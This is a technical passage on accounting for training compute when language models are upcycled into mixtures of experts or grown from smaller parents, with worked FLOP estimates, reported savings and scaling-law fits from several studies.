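Large developers had adopted upcycling by 2024. Muennighoff and colleagues list MiniCPM, Qwen2 and, reportedly, Mixtral as examples, but say that their makers gave few details. Marco-MoE, a family of multilingual models from Alibaba, is a recent and well-documented case. Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) cut the feed-forward blocks of a dense model, Qwen3-0.6B, into slices and used Drop-Upcycling to turn the slices into up to 256 experts per layer. They then trained the result on 5.1 trillion tokens. The larger version, Marco-Mini, has 17.3 billion parameters, of which 0.86 billion are active.

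Its own compute is

6 × (0.86 × 10⁹) × (5.1 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.6 × 10²² FLOP.

Jiang and colleagues list 1.56 × 10²³ FLOP for Marco-Mini, six times its own training compute. The difference is almost exactly the compute used to train its parent. They put Qwen3's pretraining at up to 36 trillion tokens, or 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP for a model with 0.6 billion parameters. They don't explain the figure in the comparison, but it appears to be cumulative compute. For the smaller Marco-Nano, their figure is about 5% below the sum of the model's own compute and its parent's. Counting the parent's training puts Marco-Mini above the European Union's threshold of 10²³ FLOP, though its own compute is well below it.

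The paper compares Marco-Mini with Qwen3-4B, which took 8.64 × 10²³ FLOP to train. Marco-Mini scored 63.7 on English tests and 50.9 on general multilingual tests, compared with 63.3 and 48.3 for Qwen3-4B. It did slightly better with 18% of the compute, or 3% if the parent is left out. The reported figure, which includes the parent, is fairer here, though it doesn't seem to include the compute used by the larger models that wrote or translated some of the training text.

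Nobody knows how much of Marco-Mini's performance comes from its parent. Upcycling clearly sped up learning in a test run of 100 billion tokens, but that run used only about 0.4% of the parent's compute, while the final run of 5.1 trillion tokens used about 20%. A comparison at that length would have doubled the project's compute.

### A 7-billion-parameter parent in FLOP

Suppose a developer starts with a dense model with 7 billion parameters, whose training on 2 trillion tokens took 8.4 × 10²² FLOP. The developer converts every layer to eight experts, with two active per token, and trains the resulting model on another 0.4 trillion tokens.

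The number of active parameters depends on how the weights divide between attention and feed-forward blocks. In the design that Liew and colleagues use, each layer has 4 units of attention weights and 12 units of feed-forward weights, 16 in total. After conversion, a token passes through 4 + (2 × 12) = 28 units, and the layer stores 4 + (8 × 12) = 100. Active parameters are therefore 28/16 = 1.75 times the dense model's, or 12.25 billion. Total parameters are 100/16 = 6.25 times, or 43.75 billion. (This ignores the embeddings, which aren't copied.)

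The child's own compute is

6 × (12.25 × 10⁹) × (0.4 × 10¹²) = 2.94 × 10²² FLOP,

or 35% of the parent's. Choosing the wrong N changes the answer a lot.

| N used in 6ND | Own compute | Share of the parent's compute |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion (the dense parent's) | 1.68 × 10²² | 20% |
| 12.25 billion (active) | 2.94 × 10²² | 35% |
| 43.75 billion (total) | 1.05 × 10²³ | 125% |

Calculating the run's compute from total parameters overstates it about 3.6-fold. The result would be above 10²³ FLOP without any inherited compute, and would suggest that the run had passed even Komatsuzaki's crossover. Counting only tokens errs in the opposite direction and gives 20%.

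GPU time is a less reliable check on compute for a mixture of experts than it was for Llama 2. Muennighoff and colleagues' mixture processed 23,600 tokens per second on each GPU, while a dense model with the same number of active parameters processed 37,500. An analyst who estimated the mixture's FLOP from GPU time and assumed the dense model's efficiency would get a figure about 60% too high. Tao and colleagues also found that their early software slowed down as they added experts, although the useful work per token hardly changed.

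Cumulative compute is 8.4 × 10²² + 2.94 × 10²² ≈ 1.13 × 10²³ FLOP. The experts' weights are eight copies of the same numbers, but the parent's training counts only once. The total would be the same with Drop-Upcycling, even though that method discards half of each expert's copied weights.

Estimating scratch-equivalent compute requires an assumption about where the crossover falls. If the upcycled model stops training before the curves cross, its scratch-equivalent compute is at most the compute at the crossing point, because a from-scratch model trained to that point matches an upcycled model trained for longer than this one. The closest precedent is OLMo-1B, which has the same number of tokens and the same arrangement of experts. If the crossover again came at 0.5 trillion tokens, scratch-equivalent compute would be at most 3.7 × 10²² FLOP, and the reuse credit at most 7.4 × 10²¹ FLOP,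 or 9% of the parent's compute. If it came at 120% of the parent's compute, the credit could be up to 7.1 × 10²² FLOP, or 85% of the parent's compute.

The lower limit seems more accurate for a decoder-only model made by exact copying. However, OLMo-1B was trained on more than five times as many tokens per parameter as this parent, which probably made its crossover come earlier. If the lower limit is right, the model's cumulative compute is about three times what it would take to train an equally good one from scratch.

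### When the experts are trained separately

Branch-Train-MiX, which Meta researchers proposed in 2024, makes the experts different before combining them. A developer copies a dense model, called the seed, and trains each copy on a different kind of text. The feed-forward blocks of these specialist models become the experts. The other layers have to be shared, so the developer averages them across the specialists, as in an ordinary merge. The developer then trains the combined model so that the router learns which expert to use.

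Nakamura and colleagues tested the method with their 1.5-billion-parameter model as the seed. They trained three copies of it as specialists, one on Japanese, one on English and one on code, using 100 billion tokens for each. They then built a mixture of eight experts, using two copies of the feed-forward blocks from each specialist and from the seed, and trained it on 500 billion tokens.

| Part of the ancestry | Compute (10²¹ FLOP) |
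|---|---|
| Seed, 1 trillion tokens | 11.76 |
| Three specialists, 100 billion tokens each | 3.53 |
| Mixture, 500 billion tokens | 9.05 |
| Cumulative compute | 24.34 |
| Plain sum of the parents' totals, plus the mixture | 59.62 |

The plain sum is more than twice the cumulative figure because it counts the seed four times, once directly and once through each specialist. The paper lists 12.58 × 10²¹ FLOP for this model, which includes the specialists and the mixture but not the seed. Leaving out the seed is reasonable when comparing methods that all start from the same one, but the resulting figure is neither own nor cumulative compute as defined here.

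The mixture of specialists scored 38.6, compared with 37.4 for exact copying. It also used 39% more compute after the seed, so the gain may come partly from the extra training. Drop-Upcycling scored 40.3 without any specialists. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that experts inside a layer need to differ in some way other than the subjects they know, since the router assigns single tokens, not whole documents.

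In compute accounting, the method mainly moves training from the child model to its parents. If the same developer trains the specialists, their 3.53 × 10²¹ FLOP counts as inherited compute only because the weights were combined after that training. If the developer downloads specialists that others made from one seed, the final run may be the only training it does, and that run can be short because the experts already differ at the start.

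## What does starting a large model from a smaller one save?

Model growth makes a network deeper, wider or both without changing its type, whereas upcycling turns a dense model into a different type of network. Papers on growth report savings of about 5% to more than half of the larger model's training compute. These figures are hard to compare because some include the compute used to train the smaller model and others don't.

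### How to enlarge a trained network

Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens (2015), in *Net2Net*, showed how to widen a layer without changing what the network computes. Suppose a layer has two units, which for some input have the values 3 and 4, and the next layer multiplies these by 2 and 5:

2 × 3 + 5 × 4 = 26.

To add a third unit, the developer copies the second one with all its incoming weights, so the copy also has the value 4. The developer then splits the outgoing weight of 5 equally between the original and the copy:

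2 × 3 + 2.5 × 4 + 2.5 × 4 = 26.

The output stays the same for every input because the copy always has the same value as the original. As with copied experts, the two units have to diverge before the extra size helps. Chen and colleagues therefore add a little noise to the copies, unless training is already random enough to separate them.

A developer can also add depth without changing the model's output by inserting layers that pass their input through unchanged. This is easy in a transformer, the usual architecture for language models, because each layer adds to its input instead of replacing it, so a new layer that adds zero has no effect until training changes it.

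Other methods copy trained layers, which changes the output. In a toy network where layer 1 doubles a number and layer 2 adds 1, an input of 1 gives 3.

| Method | Order of layers | Output for an input of 1 | Same as the parent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 1, 2 | 3 | |
| Inserting layers that do nothing | 1, new, 2, new | 3 | Yes |
| Stacking | 1, 2, 1, 2 | 7 | No |
| Duplicating each layer in place | 1, 1, 2, 2 | 6 | No |

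The damage is usually smaller in real transformers than in the toy network, because each layer changes its input only slightly. Wang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sunk Costs*, duplicated every layer of a language model in place. Before any further training, its average score on a set of multiple-choice tests fell only from 40.1 to 39.4. In a similar model that normalises its numbers after each addition, as BERT and other early transformers did, the score fell from 37.4 to 29.1, about what guessing would give.

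*SOLAR 10.7B* (2023) uses a variant called depth up-scaling, which joins two overlapping copies of the parent. With a six-layer parent, the developer might drop the last two layers of one copy and the first two of the other, giving the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 4, 5, 6. At the join, the sequence goes back only from layer 4 to layer 3, whereas stacking would go back from layer 6 to layer 1. Dropping m layers from each copy of an n-layer parent gives a child with 2(n − m) layers. *XMainframe* (2024) describes using this method with m = 6 to grow a programming model from 30 layers to 48, and from 7 to 10.5 billion parameters. Models built like this start out worse than their parents but recover quickly with further training.

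An algorithm can also choose how to combine the old layers. In LiGO, a method from Wang, Panda and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Grow Pretrained Models for Efficient Transformer Training*, each new layer is a weighted mix of all the old ones. If a weight is 0.40 in layer 1 and 0.80 in layer 2, a new layer made of 70% of the first and 30% of the second gets

0.7 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.80 = 0.52.

LiGO widens layers by mixing the rows and columns of their weight matrices. Stacking, in-place duplication and Net2Net's widening are special cases of LiGO with fixed mixing proportions. LiGO sets the proportions through 100 steps of gradient training, which lowers the larger model's initial error but doesn't guarantee the same output as the smaller model.

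Preserving the parent's output when growing a model avoids a period of recovery, but it seems to matter little for the final saving. Du, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Stacking Your Transformers*, compared eight ways of growing a model, and stacking did best even though it changes the output. Adding 20% random noise to the new neurons also improved a widening method that had preserved the output exactly.

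### Savings that leave out the parent

With E for scratch-equivalent compute, c for own compute and R for reuse credit, as before, and P for the parent's training compute, a paper can report either of two savings:

saving without the parent = (E − c) / E = R / E,

saving with the parent = (E − c − P) / E = (R − P) / E.

The first matters to a developer who already has the parent, and the second to one who would have to train it.

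Chen and colleagues reported the first kind. They trained a narrow version of Inception, an image classifier, and widened it to the standard size. The widened network reached its final accuracy after about 3 million training steps, while a standard network starting from random weights needed about 5 million, so widening saved about 40% of the steps. The narrow network had about 30% as many weights in most layers. If it also trained for 5 million steps, it used about 30% of the standard network's compute, and including that reduces the saving to about 10%. The method was meant for researchers who train one variant of a network after another, so they would already have the narrow network.

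Wang, Panda and colleagues report that LiGO saved 44.7% of the compute needed to train BERT-Base, a 2018 language model, by growing it from a smaller model. Their figure includes the 100 steps that set the proportions in which the smaller model's weights are combined, but apparently not the smaller model's own training. A standard transformer layer of width d has about 12d² weights, so BERT-Base, with 12 layers of width 768, has about 85 million weights excluding embeddings, and the smaller model, with 6 layers of width 512, has about 19 million. If both trained on the same number of tokens, training the smaller model took about 22% as much compute as training BERT-Base from scratch, and counting it leaves about half of the reported saving.

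Other results from the paper look worse after the same correction. Growing GPT2-Medium from GPT2-Base saved 22.5%, but the parent has 28% as many weights, so the two runs together would take about 6% more compute than training from scratch. For BERT-Large, starting from BERT-Base saved 45.2% and starting from the smallest model saved 30.3%. Counting the parents' training reduces these savings to about 17% and 24%, so the smaller parent is the better choice for a developer who has neither. These estimates assume that the parents trained for as long as the children would have from scratch. Training the parent for less time would increase the net saving if the parent was still as useful.

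### Savings that include the parent

Shen, Walsh and colleagues (2022), in *Staged Training for Transformer Language Models*, planned the small model's training as the first stage of the large model's, and counted the compute of every stage. They reasoned that a small model improves faster per FLOP at first but levels off sooner, so the developer should enlarge it when its progress slows. Their methods for enlarging the model preserve its output. To double the width, they place two copies of each weight matrix along the diagonal of a larger matrix, fill the rest with zeros, and halve the weights of the last layer. To double the depth, they insert layers that initially leave their input unchanged. They also enlarge the optimizer's saved state, because training became unstable when they reset it.

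The saving depended heavily on the length of the from-scratch run used for comparison. For GPT2-Large, with 768 million parameters, doubling the depth twice saved 30.0% compared with a run of 5,000 steps, 14.5% compared with one of 10,000 and 10.4% compared with one of 14,000. The researchers consider 10,000 steps roughly the right length for this model. Each saving is about 1,500 steps of the large model, so growth gave it a roughly fixed head start that made up a smaller share of a longer run. Unlike the head start of the upcycled OLMo-1B, it didn't disappear with longer training.

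Masked structural growth, published in 2024, enlarges a model in steps within one run. According to Du and colleagues, it gives the new parts random weights and masks them at first, so that the model's output stays the same. They claim in the paper's title that it makes pretraining twice as fast. *FLM-101B* (2023) used these methods to grow a language model from 16 to 51 and then 101 billion parameters on a budget of $100,000.

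*FLM-101B* puts the saving at more than 50%, a figure that comes from the growth schedule alone. A model that grows linearly from zero over its training text takes half as much compute as one trained at full size throughout, and less than half if most of the growth comes late. The compute count is correct, but it represents a saving only if the grown model is as good as one trained at full size on all of the text. The paper compares its model with earlier ones of similar size, such as GPT-3, and not with the same model trained from scratch.

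Du and colleagues did run such controls. They trained a model with 400 million parameters on 10 billion tokens, enlarged it to 1.1 billion parameters in eight ways, and trained each version on another 97.5 billion tokens. Training the smaller model took as much compute as training the larger one on 2.5 billion tokens, so each version could fairly be compared with a model of the larger size trained from scratch on 100 billion. Adding depth helped unless the new layers were random, but none of the four ways of adding width helped. Stacking did best, slightly ahead of learned growth.

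The main result in "Stacking Your Transformers" is for a 7-billion-parameter model grown by stacking copies of a model with a quarter of the layers. The grown model reached the same error with 194 billion tokens' worth of compute as a model trained from scratch did with 300 billion. The paper calls this a 54.6% speedup, because 300 is 54.6% more than 194, but the compute saving is 1 − 194/300, or about 35%.

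The parent accounts for only 2.5 billion of the 194 billion tokens, and the child's own training accounts for the other 191.5 billion. The reuse credit is therefore 300 − 191.5 = 108.5 billion tokens, about 43 times the compute used to train the parent. Barnett caps the credit at the parent's own compute, which is wrong for growth from a briefly trained parent.

The advantage also lasted as training continued. In a run with 410 million parameters, the speedup was 53.1% at 400 billion tokens and 31.0% at 700 billion. Although the percentage fell, the saving rose from about 139 billion tokens to about 166 billion. Du and colleagues extrapolate that some advantage would remain after 8 trillion tokens, more than ten times as many as they trained on.

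They don't have a theory of why stacking works so well. The copied weights do need some training, because stacking untrained layers gave no benefit, while a parent trained on just 1 billion tokens already gave a clear one. They fit the best number of tokens for the parent, d, as

log₁₀ d = 0.88 × log₁₀ N + 163.27 / log₁₀ C − 5.74,

where N is the child's parameter count and C the total budget in FLOP. For a model with 7 billion parameters and a budget of 1.26 × 10²² FLOP (300 billion tokens from scratch), this gives about 20 billion tokens, or under 2% of the budget. One weakness of these experiments is that the team set the learning rate to fall over a longer run than they completed. The models they compared had therefore not finished their learning-rate decay, and a full decay might have narrowed or widened the gap.

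The table collects the stated savings. Its last column uses the estimates above for Net2Net and LiGO.

| Method and child | Stated saving | Parent included? | Saving with the parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Net2Net*, widened Inception | 40% | No | about 10% |
| LiGO, BERT-Base | 44.7% | Apparently not | about 22% |
| LiGO, GPT2-Medium | 22.5% | Apparently not | none |
| Staged training, GPT2-Large, 10,000 steps | 14.5% | Yes | 14.5% |
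| Masked structural growth | about half the training time | Yes, as part of the same run | about half the training time |
| *FLM-101B* | over 50% | Yes | not measured |
| Stacking, 7 billion parameters | 35% (a 54.6% speedup) | Yes | 35% |
| *Beyond Sunk Costs*, 70 billion parameters | 6.18 points of accuracy for equal extra compute | No | not measured |

### Growing a model that has already trained for a long time

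The parents in the stacking experiments had barely trained, but a developer reusing an existing model usually starts from one that has trained for a long time. Wang, Ding and colleagues at Microsoft Research Asia studied that case. Their small test model is a 20-layer mixture of experts with 3.5 billion parameters, 0.7 billion of them active. Doubling the layers gives 6.7 billion parameters, 1.0 billion of them active.

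For these parents, duplicating layers in place worked better than stacking. The group grew the test model both ways after 24,000 steps, or about 100 billion tokens. After another 14,000 steps, the model with layers duplicated in place scored 46.0 and the stacked one 43.7. Duplicating in place also worked better when they quadrupled the number of layers.

They then repeated the test with parents that had trained for less, to find where the difference begins. They compared each parent's training with the compute-optimal amount from the Chinchilla scaling law, about 20 tokens per active parameter. For this parent, that is 6 × N × 20N, or about 5.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The two methods performed about equally when the parent had trained for less than this, and in-place duplication did better when it had trained for more. In the stacking experiments with children of 1.1 to 7 billion parameters, the parents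 had trained for about 0.3 to 1.25 times the optimal amount, so the two papers' results don't contradict each other.

Wang, Ding and colleagues explain the difference by the size of the weights. In well-trained models, the average weight tends to be larger in later layers. Stacking puts a copy of the first layer directly after the last, so the average weight suddenly drops by about ten times the normal difference between neighbouring layers, and training has to repair this. In-place duplication keeps the gradual rise. The pattern appears in training at about the same point as the advantage, which supports the explanation but doesn't prove it.

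The group also grew the model by doubling the number of experts from 64 to 128 and the number active per token from 4 to 8. New experts copied with 1% noise did about a point better than exact copies, and experts with random weights did much worse. Upcycling needs far more noise because its router starts out random, while here the router is already trained. Adding experts helped less than adding layers. Doing both gave about the same result in either order.

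### When to grow

To find the best time to grow a model, Wang, Ding and colleagues took 12 checkpoints from the small model's training, between 8,000 and 96,000 steps, and doubled the number of layers in each. In the first test, they trained every grown model with the same additional compute, about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. In the second, they fixed the total at about 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, including the small model's training, so growing later left less compute for training the grown model.

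| Parent's steps | Parent's compute (10²⁰ FLOP) | Final score, equal extra compute | Average of last scores, equal total compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (from scratch) | 0 | 38.8 | 45.8 |
| 8,000 | 1.4 | 42.1 | 47.0 |
| 16,000 | 2.8 | 44.7 | 47.4 |
| 32,000 | 5.7 | 46.8 | 47.1 |
| 48,000 | 8.5 | 47.2 | 46.5 |
| 64,000 | 11.3 | 47.8 | 45.4 |
| 96,000 | 17.0 | 48.5 | not tested |

The paper emphasises the first test, in which a longer-trained parent nearly always gave a better child. But the longer-trained parents were also better models before growth. The 96,000-step parent already scored 48.1, and growing it and training it further added less than half a point. Growth helped the 24,000-step parent much more, raising its score from 40.1 to 46.0. With a similar amount of extra compute at its original size, that parent reached only about 42.

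The second test examines whether growing a model is worthwhile if the developer has to train the parent too. Growing the model after 8,000 to 48,000 steps gave slightly better results, by about one point on average, than training the large model from scratch. After 64,000 steps, the parent had used nearly the whole budget and the child did slightly worse than the model trained from scratch. Wang, Ding and colleagues recommend that the extra compute be at least of the same order of magnitude as the parent's. The test can't confirm that growing after 2% of the budget is best, because the earliest parent had already used 12%.

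The detailed results also allow a rough estimate of the reuse credit. The model grown after 16,000 steps scored 44.7 after 14,000 more steps, which took about 3.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP by 6ND. The model trained from scratch reached that score after about 32,000 steps, or 8.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The credit is therefore about 4.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 1.6 times the parent's compute. Scores vary by up to about a point between measurements, so the credit could be off by more than a quarter. Even so, the ratio of credit to parent compute is far below the 43 for the stacked model, whose parent had used under 1% of the compute of the from-scratch run.

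### From 17 to 70 billion parameters

Wang, Ding and colleagues then applied both kinds of growth to a larger model. They first trained a 17-billion-parameter mixture of experts on about 600 billion tokens. Next, they doubled its layers from 28 to 56 and trained the resulting 35-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens. Finally, they doubled its experts from 96 to 192 and trained the resulting 70-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens.

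The paper gives 7 × 10²¹ FLOP for the first stage. The other two follow from 6ND with the active parameters listed in its appendix:

35 billion: 6 × (3.52 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10¹¹) ≈ 6.3 × 10²¹ FLOP,

70 billion: 6 × (5.64 × 10⁹) × (1 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3.4 × 10²¹ FLOP.

| Model | Active parameters | Tokens in this stage | Own compute (10²¹ FLOP) | Cumulative compute (10²¹ FLOP) | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
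| 17 billion | 2.17 billion | 600 billion | 7.0 | 7.0 | 58.6 |
| 35 billion | 3.52 billion | 300 billion | 6.3 | 13.3 | 62.0 |
| 70 billion | 5.64 billion | 100 billion | 3.4 | 16.7 | 64.2 |

The first figure is the least certain. The 60,000 steps of the first stage would come to a trillion tokens at the batch size given in the appendix, so the batches were presumably smaller for part of that stage.

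The final model's own compute is 3.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 20% of its cumulative compute. The paper instead treats both later stages as extra compute, for a total of 9.7 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 58%. If the group had described the whole project as one training run with two changes of size, all 1.67 × 10²² FLOP would count as own compute. The weights and the cumulative compute would be the same in each case.

An outsider who knew only the final size and the total of a trillion tokens would overestimate the training compute. Multiplying 6 by the final active parameters and all the tokens gives 3.4 × 10²² FLOP, twice the correct figure, because most of the tokens went through a smaller model. Using total parameters instead gives 4.1 × 10²³ FLOP.

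The 70-billion-parameter model scored 6.18 points higher than a model trained from scratch with the same extra compute, a relative gain of 10.6%. This comparison leaves out the 7 × 10²¹ FLOP used to train the first model. The paper doesn't give the size of the from-scratch model, and its detailed results include no from-scratch run with 35 or 70 billion parameters. The from-scratch model may therefore have been smaller, in which case part of the gain comes from the larger architecture.

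A second comparison holds total compute fixed. The group trained the 17-billion model for another 44,000 steps, which at the stated batch size took 9.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, almost exactly as much as the two grown stages. The 17-billion model then scored 61.7, which was 2.46 points less than the 70-billion model. (The paper's text gives the gap as 2.96 points, but its tables and its 4.0% relative gain both imply 2.46.) This is good evidence that a developer with a well-trained small model should enlarge it instead of training it further at the same size. The comparison doesn't measure the reuse credit, because that would require training the 70-billion design from scratch until it scored 64.2.

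### Other large grown models

Many developers who grow a model start from one that another company trained. *Optimal Transport Depth Up-Scaling* (2025) tests several methods of expanding Meta's Llama-3.1-8B from 32 to 48 layers, which brings it to 11.5 billion parameters. If the original model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, as Llama 3 8B was, its training took about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP. Each billion tokens of further training adds about 7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, so a developer would need to train the larger model on about 10 trillion tokens to match that.

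LLaMA Pro, one of the methods it tests, needs less compute per token than 6N. It inserts a copied layer after every two old ones, sets the copy's contribution to zero at first, and trains only the new layers. Only a third of the layers need weight gradients, so the total falls to about 4.7N per token. Using 6ND would therefore overstate the child's own compute by more than a quarter.

The most extreme case is Tele-FLM-1T, a model with about a trillion parameters. Its parent has 52 billion parameters and, according to the *Tele-FLM Technical Report* (2024), matches larger models trained on more data. *52B to 1T* (2024) gives the number of tokens for each stage:

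| Stage | Tokens | Own compute (10²³ FLOP) | Cumulative compute (10²³ FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 billion parameters | 2,003 billion | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| 102 billion parameters | 300 billion | 1.8 | 8.1 |
| 1 trillion parameters | 15.7 billion | 0.9 | 9.0 |

The final stage used just under 10²³ FLOP, the European Union's lower threshold, and about a tenth of the cumulative compute. Applying 6ND to a trillion parameters and all 2.3 trillion tokens would give 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is about 150 times what the final stage used and above the higher threshold of 10²⁵.

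This schedule saved 94% of the compute of a full-size run, as calculated by the method in *FLM-101B*. But the trillion-parameter model trained on only 15.7 billion tokens at its final size, or about one token for every 64 parameters, so it is very unlikely to be as good as a model trained at that size on all 2.3 trillion tokens. Its scratch-equivalent compute is probably far below 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but nobody has trained the same design from scratch to check.

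## Is a unit of the parent's compute worth as much as a unit of new compute?

The reuse credits in the last two sections range from below zero, for an upcycled model trained past the crossover, to about 43 times the parent's compute, for a model grown from a briefly trained parent. Most come from single pairs of runs, but two studies from the Tokyo company SB Intuitions trained many parents and children for different lengths of time and fitted formulas to the results. The formulas can be used to compare a FLOP of parent training with a FLOP of child training.

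### A scaling law for upcycling

Liew and colleagues trained dense models of six sizes, from 15 million to 1 billion parameters, on web text. They upcycled checkpoints from these runs by exact copying and trained the resulting mixtures for various lengths of time. D₁ is the number of tokens the parent trained on, and D₂ is the number the mixture trained on afterwards. At 0.1 billion parameters they tested a grid of five values of D₁ by five of D₂. The longest parent run, for the 1-billion-parameter model, was about 74 billion tokens. For mixtures of eight experts with two active per token, the final loss (prediction error) is

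L = A × D₁^(−α₁) × D₂^(−α₂ + α₃ ln D₁) + B × N^(−β) + E.

E is the loss that remains however large the model is and however long it trains. The term with N, the dense parent's parameter count, is the loss due to limited size. The first term is the loss that training can remove. The parent's training lowers it through D₁^(−α₁), which gives the child a better start, and the child's training lowers it further through the power of D₂. The unusual part, α₃ ln D₁, which the paper calls the interaction term, makes the exponent on D₂ smaller as D₁ grows, so a child with a longer-trained parent improves more slowly.

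The evidence for the interaction term is good for some designs and weak for others. Liew and colleagues predicted each result on the grid from all the others. With eight experts and two active, leaving out the interaction tripled the typical error, from 0.0031 to 0.0095. With four experts and two active, it raised the error only from 0.0081 to 0.0085. They explain the interaction in the way already suggested for OLMo-1B, that copies of a well-trained block do not easily become different from each other.

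### What the fitted values imply

The fitted values are A = 16.3, α₁ = 0.043, α₂ = 0.085, α₃ = 0.000798, B = 8.53, β = 0.112 and E = 0.165. D must be in tokens and the logarithm must be natural, because that combination reproduces the paper's result that the best D₂ grows as the 1.8th power of model size for parents trained on 2 trillion tokens, like Llama 2. A base-10 logarithm would give a power of about 1.5.

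The effective exponent on D₂ for a parent trained on 20 billion tokens, and for one trained on 2 trillion, is

0.085 − 0.000798 × ln(2 × 10¹⁰) = 0.0661,

0.085 − 0.000798 × ln(2 × 10¹²) = 0.0624.

Training the parent a hundred times as much therefore lowers the exponent by only about 6%. Using ten times as many new tokens cuts the first term of the formula by 14.1% with the first parent and by 13.4% with the second.

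The table applies the formula to the earlier example, a 7-billion-parameter parent upcycled to eight experts and trained on another 0.4 trillion tokens. The fourth column uses a separate formula that Liew and colleagues fitted to mixtures trained from random weights.

| Parent's tokens | Effective exponent | Child's loss after 0.4 trillion new tokens | Tokens needed from scratch for the same loss | Value of one more parent FLOP, in new FLOP |
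|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion | 0.0661 | 1.84 | 0.12 trillion | about 11 |
| 200 billion | 0.0642 | 1.80 | 0.21 trillion | 1.2 |
| 2 trillion | 0.0624 | 1.75 | 0.40 trillion | 0.12 |

The last column compares the effects of small increases in training compute. For the parent trained on 2 trillion tokens, 1% more parent training (8.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP) lowers the first term by 0.022%, and 1% more training of the child (2.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP) lowers it by 0.062%. Per FLOP, extra parent training therefore lowers the term about an eighth as much as extra training of the child. For the parent trained on 20 billion tokens, it lowers the term about eleven times as much, because that parent has had very little training.

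The reuse credit can be low even when the next FLOP of parent training has a high value. With the 20-billion-token parent, a mixture trained from scratch would need less than a third of the child's new tokens to reach the same loss, so the credit is negative. With the 2-trillion-token parent, the credit is about zero.

These figures are rough. The example has seven times as many parameters as the largest dense model in the study, and its parent trained on 27 times as many tokens. The formula missed held-out results by about 0.015. At 0.4 trillion tokens, an error of that size changes the credit by about 0.1 trillion tokens, or 8% of the parent's compute. The strength of the interaction is also uncertain. When Liew and colleagues fitted the 0.1-billion-parameter models alone, α₃ was about 0.008, ten times the value in the combined fit. α₃ doesn't depend on the choice of token unit, so that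 choice can't explain the difference.

A longer-trained parent gives a better child, although the child improves more slowly. With the combined fit, a shorter-trained parent would give the better child only after more than 10²³ new tokens, far more than anyone could use. In slides on the paper, Liew and colleagues summarise the result as overtrained dense models being harder to upcycle, which is true only of how fast the child improves.

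### The threshold D*

Liew and colleagues also calculate a threshold, D*, beyond which training from scratch is more efficient. It is the number of tokens at which a mixture trained from scratch on D* tokens matches an upcycled one whose parent trained on D* tokens and which then trained on D* more. They approximate it as

D* ≈ 4 × (N / 10⁹)^(−0.7 + 0.04 ln(N / 10⁹)) billion tokens.

This gives 4 billion tokens for a parent with 1 billion parameters and about 1.2 billion for one with 7 billion.

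The definition of D* assumes that the parent also trained on only D* tokens, so D* should not be used as a limit on new tokens for every parent of a given size. For a 7-billion-parameter parent trained on 2 trillion tokens, the same fitted formulas put the crossover at about 0.4 trillion new tokens, more than 300 times D*.

Neither crossover is well determined. For the 1-billion-parameter parent, the two curves that define D* stay within about 0.02 of each other from 4 billion to 1 trillion tokens, which is little more than the error of the fit. OLMo-1B provides an outside check. For a parent of roughly that size trained on 2 trillion tokens, the formulas predict that the upcycled model's loss will be about 0.03 lower after 0.5 trillion new tokens. Muennighoff and colleagues found the two models level at that point. The error is small for such a long extrapolation, but large enough to give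 the wrong decision about whether to upcycle for a run of that length.

If no parent exists, the fitted formulas predict better results from training the final design directly. Liew and colleagues looked for the best split of a fixed compute budget between a dense parent and an upcycled child, and even that split did worse than using the whole budget on one dense model or one mixture. Komatsuzaki's image experiment also supported direct training. Tao and colleagues explain that the dense stage uses compute that could have trained the mixture. They still consider upcycling potentially attractive if a compatible dense model already exists and the further training is short.

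### The same pattern in continued pretraining and growth

Liew and Kato (2025, revised February 2026) extended the work to dense models in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, using more than 450 runs, again with parents of up to 1 billion parameters. They studied continued pretraining on code or mathematics, and growth by stacking or widening layers. The same formula fitted best in all eight settings they compared. For a 0.1-billion-parameter parent with its depth doubled by stacking, leaving out the interaction term raised the error from 0.0028 to 0.0078.

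Their longest runs show the effect without any formula. In these runs, they stacked parents with 0.5 billion parameters, trained on either 9 or 74 billion tokens, into children with 1 billion parameters.

| New tokens | Loss, parent trained on 9 billion | Loss, parent trained on 74 billion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 148 billion | 2.1997 | 2.1913 | 0.0083 |
| 185 billion | 2.1823 | 2.1764 | 0.0060 |
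| 221 billion | 2.1780 | 2.1728 | 0.0052 |
| 258 billion | 2.1659 | 2.1616 | 0.0043 |

Giving the parent eight times as much training still lowered the child's loss at the end of the child's training, but by only half as much as it had earlier. The extra parent training took about 2.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP and lowered the child's final loss by 0.0043. Training the child on 258 billion new tokens instead of 148 billion took about 6.9 × 10²⁰ more FLOP and lowered its loss by about 0.034. Per FLOP, the parent's extra training lowered the loss about 0.4 times as much as the child's did. The random error in each loss is 0.0012 to 0.0016, so the true ratio could be anywhere from about a quarter to two thirds.

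In a much smaller model, grown from 15 to 30 million parameters, the benefit of more parent training was no longer measurable after 27.7 billion new tokens. Parents trained on 0.29 and 9.2 billion tokens, a 32-fold difference, gave children with losses of 3.056 and 3.054, with an error of about 0.006.

The formula predicts that the curves then cross, so that children of shorter-trained parents end up better. Liew and Kato looked for this crossing at both sizes and found no clear evidence. Their results show that extra parent training can lose its value, but not that it eventually does harm. The cause of this loss is also unsettled. In continued pretraining, longer-trained parents had larger gradients, which may mean that their weights are harder to adjust. The size of the weights showed no clear pattern.

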